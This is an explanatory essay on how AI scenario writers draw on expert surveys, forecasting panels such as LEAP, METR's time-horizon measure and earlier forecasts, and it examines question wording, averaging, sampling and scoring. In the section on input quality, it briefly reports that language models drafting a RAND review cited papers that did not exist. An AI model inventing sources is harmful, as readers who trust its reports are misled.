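# How Expert Views and Earlier Forecasts Are Used to Build Scenarios of AI's Future

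## How expert views and forecasts become a scenario

Scenarios of artificial intelligence are written accounts of how the technology could develop and affect the economy, security and daily life. Government departments, international organisations, research institutes and small independent groups write them, mostly to test plans against futures that nobody can rule out. Before writing, they read other people's forecasts, extend trends in data, and question specialists. Expert elicitation is any planned procedure for drawing judgements from knowledgeable people, such as a survey, interview, workshop or panel. A prior forecast is one published before the scenario work began that the writers use as material.

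### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast states how likely something is, or when it will happen, in a way that people can later check. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047. One outcome cannot prove a 50 percent forecast wrong, so forecasters can build a track record only by answering many questions.

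Checking a forecast also requires a target that everyone can recognise. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives chess as the success story. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. HLMI has no agreed rating scale like the one used in chess.

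A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows one path from the AI systems of the time to AI that automates AI research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report arguments for and against such detailed scenarios. Defenders say the detail forces critics to name the step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that a scenario can be implausible even when each of its steps is plausible. The arithmetic supports the sceptics. If ten steps each have an 80 percent chance, given the steps before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

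A scenario can still be useful when people disagree about how likely it is. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its likelihood. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AI forecasts in the same way, as tools for structuring scenarios.

### The order of work

Teams differ in the details but usually follow the same order. Suppose a labour ministry wants scenarios of office work in 2035. The team first frames the question by setting the topic, the year and the intended users. It then collects literature and prior forecasts. Next it consults experts, perhaps in workshops, as the UK government did for its AI 2030 scenarios, or through a Delphi panel, whose members answer anonymously in rounds. The team uses this material to pick its critical uncertainties, the factors it considers both very important and very uncertain. An ageing workforce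 matters a great deal but is fairly predictable, so it becomes part of the background in every scenario. The team combines the uncertainties into candidate futures, writes up a few of them and sends the drafts to reviewers, whose objections often lead it to redo a step or two.

Many teams build scenarios with morphological analysis, in which they list the possible outcomes of several factors, form all combinations and remove those that contradict themselves. Suppose a ministry chooses three factors with two outcomes each. AI either does most office tasks reliably or needs constant checking by people. Offices either run almost without staff or keep most of their staff. The best systems either belong to a few companies or are free for anyone to download. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

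| | AI ability | Offices | Best systems | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | Almost no staff | A few companies | Keep |
| 2 | Reliable | Almost no staff | Free to download | Keep |
| 3 | Reliable | Most staff stay | A few companies | Keep |
| 4 | Reliable | Most staff stay | Free to download | Keep |
| 5 | Needs checking | Almost no staff | A few companies | Strike out |
| 6 | Needs checking | Almost no staff | Free to download | Strike out |
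| 7 | Needs checking | Most staff stay | A few companies | Keep |
| 8 | Needs checking | Most staff stay | Free to download | Keep |

Combinations 5 and 6 both fail because an office cannot have people constantly checking the AI and also have almost no people. The same reasoning applies to larger grids. Five factors with three outcomes each give 243 combinations but only 90 pairs of outcomes to examine, and each impossible pair rules out 27 combinations.

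Expert opinion shapes both the choice of factors and the decision about which combinations to strike out. Mistakes in striking out combinations are hard to see afterwards. A panel whose members all expect capable AI to transform the economy quickly might also strike out combinations 3 and 4. But Sarma and colleagues describe a camp, the "economic skeptics", who accept that AI may soon be very capable and still expect workplaces to change slowly.

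### Five jobs for an input

An expert view or a forecast can do any of five jobs in this process.

- It can set the outer bounds. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of AI companies expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at human level or better, within one to four years, while the most sceptical researchers put it in the 2050s or later. A team that wants to cover serious opinion needs scenarios near both ends.
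- It can set a date. A writer who needs AGI to arrive in a particular year can borrow a median, for example the 2033 or so that users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave in early 2026.
- It can supply a number. The computing power that goes into training the largest models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, so a story that runs three years ahead on that trend should have between 64 and 216 times as much.
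- It can help choose among candidate scenarios. The ministry could ask a panel which of its six surviving combinations are the most plausible, or which would catch the government least prepared.
- It can check a finished draft, when reviewers hold the text against evidence that the writers did not use.

The harm a bad input does depends on how it is used. An error is more serious in an outer bound, where it excludes a possible future altogether, than in a date, where it shifts the timetable of a story that may still be instructive. An input used to set the date cannot also be used to check the draft, because the two are bound to agree.

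### Range, quality and independence

Range is how widely the inputs cover plausible outcomes and serious opinion. If the ministry interviews only engineers at leading AI companies, all its scenarios may feature rapid progress and differ only in which company wins. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, warns that a narrow choice of topic or participants gives a partial view, but that a very broad one can make the exercise unmanageable.

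Quality is how well founded an input is. A good input answers a clear question, comes from people with relevant knowledge, includes their reasoning and, where possible, is backed by a record of accuracy. The wording of a survey question can greatly change the answer. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for HLMI but 2116 for the "full automation of labor", so a writer who takes either figure as the experts' date for advanced AI may shift the scenario by 69 years without noticing. Avin points out that surveys also show what people think but not why, so the writer cannot tell which answers would hold if circumstances changed. Nobody has a record of accuracy on AGI, since it has not arrived. The literature needs checking too. Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of their review and found that the drafts sometimes cited papers that did not exist.

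Inputs are independent to the extent that they rest on different evidence and reasoning, so that they don't share errors. When they are not independent, the usual distortion is false confidence. The writer drops the alternative scenario because several sources agree, although they all rest on one assumption. Sarma and colleagues somewhat overstate independence when they call expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power independent methods, and treat their common movement towards earlier dates as a stronger signal for that reason. They later observe that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Surveyed researchers and market traders also react to the same model releases, so agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

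### METR's time horizon

Recent scenarios often use a measure called the time horizon, developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. The time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

METR explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (For some tasks it has no reliable human times and relies on estimates.) An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

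p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that an AI succeeds at a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. An 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

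Time horizons appeal to scenario writers because they provide a long trend line. Models master ordinary tests so fast that nobody can connect the scores on one test to those on the next, according to the essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts easy and hard tests on one scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 of December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. The units also suit a story, because readers can picture "a week's work" more easily than a test score.

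The time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of task they can handle, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of roughly five hours. Three more doublings would bring the horizon to 40 hours, a working week. Models would reach that point in August 2027 at the seven-month pace, or in November 2026 if the horizon doubled every four months, the pace given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A scenario writer who decides how long a task AI must handle before it can automate AI research can calculate a date in the same way. The *AI 2027* team has called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

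Witkin quotes that remark in *Against the METR graph* to dispute it. He argues that the measure shows almost nothing about whether such scenarios will come true, because its tasks are unlike real work: a computer scores them all, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR accepts much of this and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, the exponential trend continued on some abilities, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, citing data from inside OpenAI. The length of real research tasks that AI could handle there with 80 percent success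 reportedly grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. So the measure is a fair guide to when AI will write a given kind of program, but a much weaker guide to when it will run a research project.

Time-horizon estimates also have statistical problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a straight extrapolation treats these tenfold steps as equal. The test also has too few hard tasks to measure the longest horizons well. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours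 were unreliable. This affected at least one careful forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast from around the start of 2026 for the best horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The Opus 4.6 estimate soon made those numbers look low, but METR's tasks could not then reliably measure a horizon as long as the median.

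When METR (2026) re-estimated its figures for 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals. The bigger worry for scenario writers is that scenarios may not be independent of each other, since those that extend the same trend will all be wrong if the trend changes. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, works one floor above METR, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, though this proves nothing about anyone's judgement.

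### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

Experts on AI disagree widely, and a scenario team has to decide how to handle this before it writes. It can average their judgements. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed elicitation methods for an OECD project on AI and human skills, note that combining many judgements reduces random error and gives decision-makers something they can use. The forecasting group Samotsvety, for example, drops the extreme answers and takes the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Under that mean, forecasts of 10 and 50 percent (odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 1) combine to 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3). A plain average would give 30 percent.

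Averaging works badly when the answers fall into separate groups. If half a panel expects AGI in 2030 and the other half in 2060, the mean is 2045, and a scenario set in that year reflects no member's view. Having the panel discuss until it agrees may not solve this, since Baret and colleagues warn that such discussion can produce groupthink. They sought consensus in their own project, but they were asking experts what AI could already do, which some experts should know. That reason for seeking consensus is much weaker for events decades away.

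Sarma and colleagues group opinions by the reasoning behind them. Their "scaling maximalists" think present methods with more computing power will reach AGI by the early 2030s, while their "paradigm shift advocates" think AGI needs new ideas and probably more time. The economic skeptics mainly argue that workplaces change slowly. Averaging the three groups' dates would mix forecasts of when AGI will be built with forecasts of when it will affect the economy. If the views are kept separate, each can become a scenario with its own causes and warning signs.

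Separate scenarios can also mislead, because readers who receive three without probabilities may assume that all are equally likely. Baret and colleagues allow a middle course, with two or three group estimates where there are distinct schools of thought. A scenario team can apply this by averaging the estimates of people who agree on how AI will develop and differ only over a number, and writing a second scenario when people disagree about how it will develop.

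## Surveys of AI researchers as a source of dates

Scenario writers who need a date for advanced AI often take it from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the first round in 2016 and further rounds in 2022 and 2023. Each round averages the views of hundreds or thousands of researchers. People usually quote the survey's estimate of a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047.

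### Who took part

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, describes the results of the 2023 survey round. The team collected the names of about 21,800 researchers who had published the year before at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15 percent) replied. They offered everyone $50 because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which made it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views on AI risk.

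To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. The HLMI date is based on answers from 1,714 people, and the date for full automation of labour is based on answers from 774.

### From answers to a date

Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. A typical set of answers for HLMI was a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. The team fitted a smooth curve from the gamma family to each person's three points. Call researcher i's curve Fᵢ(t), the probability that HLMI is feasible within t years. The survey's forecast is the plain average of all n curves:

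F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date, which people call the median, is the year in which F reaches 50 percent. It comes from averaging the researchers' curves, not from taking the middle respondent's answer. If three researchers' curves are at 90, 50 and 10 percent in 2047, the average is 50 percent, although only one of the three thinks the odds are even.

Averaging the dates themselves would not have worked, because some researchers answered "never", which the team entered as 100 million years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) calculated from the raw answers that the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

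Adamczewski also criticised the gamma curves, which have only two adjustable numbers and so often miss one of a person's three points. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave 99.98 percent. Yet when he used curves that pass through every point, the overall forecast barely changed. Replacing the mean of the curves with their median had a larger effect, putting less weight on very early and very late dates.

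### The results over three rounds

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10 percent chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50 percent chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10 percent chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50 percent chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The HLMI median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Researchers from the two venues surveyed in 2022 gave almost the same HLMI date in 2023 as those from the four added venues, so the wider sample does not explain the jump. Many respondents were probably reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out between the two rounds. If so, the 2,778 replies amount to far fewer than 2,778 independent pieces of evidence.

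Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. The survey covered 39 of these, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. For the 32 that appeared in both rounds, the expected date came forward by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved back. Researchers evidently did not derive their HLMI date from forecasts for tasks like these.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

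Half the respondents named the years in which the chance of HLMI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half named the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two forms of the question are logically equivalent, but the answers differed widely. In Adamczewski's tables, the median respondent in the first group expected the chance to reach 50 percent after 20 years. The median respondent in the second group gave a 30 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 40.

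After curve-fitting, the first group's forecast reached 50 percent in 17 years, or 2040, and the second group's in 34 years, or 2057. The published date of 2047 weights the two equally, and Grace and her colleagues do not know which form of the question gives more accurate answers. A writer who uses 2047 is therefore relying on two forecasts that differ by 17 years only because the question took two forms.

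### Tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and full automation is four times as large. Both questions are about when machines will be able to do work better and more cheaply than people, but the HLMI question covers every task and the full-automation question covers every occupation. Both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later than HLMI. Yet respondents put it 69 years later in the 2023 survey and more than 60 years later in both earlier surveys.

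Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full-automation question followed several about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about real jobs may have made people more cautious. In a preprint with the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (January 2024) added that some respondents may have dated the adoption of AI in workplaces, despite the instruction not to.

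The preprint's milestone dates suggest that many respondents did not take "every task" literally. Respondents expected AI to reach HLMI, which requires it to do every task, in 24 years, but to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. However, different random groups answered the two questions.

The median date for full automation, 2116, also falls between two groups of respondents. Adamczewski found that the probabilities they gave for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero or near certainty. The median is therefore much like the average of a panel in which some members expect AGI in 2030 and the rest expect it in 2060.

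### Two versions of 2050

Suppose the labour ministry extends its scenarios to 2050 and takes 2047 as its date for advanced AI. Its scenario for 2050 then describes a country where, for three years, machines have been able to do every job more cheaply than people. Employers may still be adopting the machines, since the definition concerns only what is feasible, but the scenario has to explain how people without wages will live and what will replace income tax.

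If the ministry uses 2116 instead, full automation is still 66 years away in 2050, and someone who starts work that year at 22 will be 88 when it arrives. The scenario then covers retraining, shrinking occupations and perhaps a shortage of electricians. With either date, the ministry can truthfully cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers as its source.

Adamczewski wants to remove this choice by merging the two questions, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He argues that readers will otherwise pick whichever figure suits them, and he has some evidence. Of 20 articles that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates; six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

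Adamczewski's advice to report the spread of answers is more useful to a ministry than a single merged date, which may suit a newspaper but hides the disagreement among respondents. The middle half of respondents gave chances from 1 to 60 percent that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048. That range gives the ministry good reason to write two different scenarios for 2050.

### Results at second hand

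Many scenario teams never see the survey's questions because they read about the results in reviews. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues define HLMI in two incompatible ways. In the summary, they define it as machines outperforming humans at every task, which is close to the survey's wording. In the methods chapter, they say the survey asked about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a definition they credit elsewhere to an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016).

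An AI that matched the typical worker in 60 percent of professions and failed in the rest would meet the older definition but fall far short of the survey's definition. The mistake also makes the 69-year gap seem unsurprising, since machines would master most professions before all of them. A reader would not learn that the survey's two targets are nearly the same and that nobody has explained the gap.

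The review also says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and her colleagues told respondents to consider capability alone. Some respondents may have misread the question and included deployment. A scenario writer who trusts the review will mistake that possible misreading for the survey's definition, and may treat 2116 as a forecast of how fast employers adopt AI.

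Other surveys use the label HLMI for different targets. In 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about machines that could do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now, and the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2060. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. The median forecast in its 2025 exercise was 2030. Listing 2060, 2047 and 2030 together as "HLMI forecasts" shows a steep trend, but part of it comes from changes in the definition and in who answered.

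Publication dates can mislead too. Writers now cite the AI Impacts results as a 2025 paper, but the researchers answered in October 2023.

### Who was missing

With a response rate of 15 percent, the survey's results may differ from the views of everyone invited. If the average chance of HLMI by 2047 was 50 percent among those who answered and 40 percent among those who did not, the average for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 40 = 41.5 percent, and it would reach 50 percent later than 2047.

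To look for such a difference, Grace and her colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely. Most of these traits had no clear link with the answers. The only one clearly linked to timing was undergraduate study in Asia. Researchers who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a fuller sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

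These checks cannot show what non-respondents thought about AI, but they make a large bias less likely. Enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the survey, since only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Grace (2025) notes in an *FAQ* on the survey's methods that a similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4 percent.

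The invitation list limits the survey's range more than non-response does. It left out engineers who do not publish at the six venues, as well as the economists and managers who know how firms adopt technology. The survey is therefore better evidence about what AI may be able to do than about what workplaces will look like.

Some earlier surveys had narrower samples. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who choose to work on AGI may well expect it soon. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the AGI groups gave the earliest dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the overall median was 2040.

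### Is human-level AI always 15 to 25 years away?

Sarma and colleagues repeat a common objection to expert dates, that forecasters place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. If that were true, a survey date would reflect a habit and contain almost no information about AI. The claim goes back to *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which examined 95 predictions and found that experts and non-experts alike most often chose dates 15 to 25 years ahead.

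Sarma and colleagues concede that the data are limited. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a revised version of the same collection, has only six predictions from before 1980. It also shows that people who predict AI in public statements name earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, so the pattern may partly reflect who chooses to make predictions in public.

The best early survey contradicts the claim. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London, and most of the 63 respondents thought human-level AI would take 50 years or more. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* treats their answers as much stronger evidence than the six early statements.

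Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this conclusion to a spreadsheet error. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction, which does not affect the finding that many predictions fall 15 to 25 years ahead.

Later surveys also do not place advanced AI a constant number of years away. The AI Impacts median for HLMI was 45 years ahead in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, and the median for full automation was never less than 93 years ahead. Only the 2023 HLMI figure falls in the supposed band. There are better reasons to distrust survey dates, chiefly that the answers change with the wording of the questions.

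### Where 2026 has overtaken the survey

Grace ran another round in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had not posted any on its blog by May 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has since published newer expert forecasts, but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still took their HLMI date from the 2023 survey.

Some of that survey's milestone forecasts are now badly out of date, most clearly in mathematics. Its median forecast of 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing open problem meant an even chance by 2050. OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 24 years before that date. According to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

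Respondents also predicted that AI would take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems fit for top journals routinely and without help. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a single model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The proving has come about two decades earlier than predicted, but the survey's milestone also requires AI to choose which theorems to prove, and OpenAI supplied these problems.

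The survey's median forecast was that in 19 years, or by 2042, an AI could run a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. That also looks late. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight research tasks, though choosing experiments is only part of producing a paper.

The two misses in mathematics probably count as one error, because both depend on the same ability. They provide little evidence about physical work such as wiring a house, for which respondents expected AI to need 17 years. A scenario writer also can't simply bring HLMI forward by the same 24 years, since that would put it in 2023, the year of the survey. But anyone who uses 2047 in a new scenario should present it as what researchers thought in October 2023, not as the latest plausible date or a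 summary of expert opinion today.

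## Forecasting panels whose answers can be scored

The AI Impacts surveys collected researchers' opinions once per round, and nobody can yet score their predicted dates for HLMI. The organisers of a standing panel ask the same people narrower questions every month. Before anyone answers, they publish the resolution criteria, which are the conditions that decide each question, and they score the answers once the outcome is known. Over time, a scenario writer can see which forecasters have been accurate and which have changed their minds.

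For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80 percent to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and one who gave 30 percent scores 0.49. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q. The score to expect is

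p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when q = p, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the score on average. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. At launch the panel had 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The Institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) and about 1,400 members of the public.

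Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons. The Institute plans to run the panel for at least three years and to start repeating early questions in the second year.

The medians for 2030 describe large changes, though much smaller ones than the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

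| | Level when asked | Expert median for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 19% | 75% |
| US electricity used for AI | 1% | 7% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% | 20% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
| Private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion | $260 billion |

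The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the assisted share of work hours at 9 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or more. To find out how much of the spread is disagreement, Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' probability distributions and split the variance of the pool in two:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' central forecasts

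If one expert expects 10 percent, another expects 30, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance within forecasts is 25 and the variance between them is 100. Disagreement then makes up 80 percent of the total variance. Across all the LEAP questions of this kind, disagreement made up 51 percent.

Disagreement between experts is a reason for a scenario team to write separate scenarios, while doubt within each expert's own forecast is a reason to use wide ranges inside every scenario. The panel's answers varied from person to person, but computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same answers as groups, so interviewing one person from each profession would not give the team its separate scenarios.

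The panel's membership is also somewhat lopsided. Among those who answered the first survey, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18 percent of those invited but only 8 percent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, and the main results hardly changed. The panel was partly funded by Open Philanthropy, which has a view on the subject. *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 under the funder's programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

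One widely quoted result was wrong when it first appeared. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But the experts had actually forecast what share of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert who was sure progress would be moderate, but expected 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 23 percent while giving the rapid scenario no chance. After critics pointed this out, the Institute revised its paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. A follow-up, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, adds that even the "slow" scenario was optimistic about household robots, so people who expected less had no option to choose.

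### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2040

In August and September 2025 the panel forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved one by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* report (2025) puts the median expert forecast at 10 percent by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said at least 81 percent and a quarter said 30 percent or less.

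In their written reasons, experts with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Experts with low forecasts tended to ignore or dismiss it. They argued that these problems need new concepts, which AI trained on known techniques could not supply, and that only one had been solved in 25 years. Because so many of the high forecasts relied on Hassabis's statement, they were less independent than their number suggests.

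OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, sooner than most people had expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that as a LEAP panellist he gave a solution by AI a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He also cites AI Impacts' December 2024 survey round, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054.

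The solution does not settle the LEAP question, however. The criteria require credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. Help counts as substantial only if a majority of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If there are no credible reports by the deadline, the answer is No.

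Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, read the prize rules before answering. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the Clay Institute counts a problem as solved only after a qualifying outlet has published the solution, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. He therefore gave 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

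A solution from September 2026 cannot pass the two-year test before September 2028. Unless the Clay Institute acknowledges it earlier, the 2027 question will resolve No, and Mayland will score 0.0004. Someone who gave 90 percent, correctly expecting AI to solve a problem in time, will score 0.81. The 2030 question could resolve No for the same reason. The Clay Institute took more than seven years to recognise the one earlier solution, and a similar delay would last until 2033. The criteria should matter much less for the 2040 question. If it resolves Yes, the most confident quarter of experts will score 0.036 or better and the most doubtful quarter 0.49 or worse.

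Some panellists were forecasting whether AI will do mathematics at the highest level by 2030, but others were forecasting how quickly a prize committee works. A scenario writer could easily misread the 2030 median of 20 percent as the chance that AI will reach that level by then.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Before LEAP, the Institute had tested whether debate could bring forecasters closer to agreement. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. Slightly more than half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on these threats. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams, where they read each other's arguments and revised their forecasts. The Institute offered prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy.

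The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. A scenario team should probably plan for a workshop to produce two accounts of AI rather than one that everyone accepts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But both underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. It did so that July. Their Brier scores on this question were 0.95 and 0.84, so the experts were less wrong, but their forecast would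 still have misled anyone planning for 2025.

### Dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when its panel expected AGI to arrive, based on a survey in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

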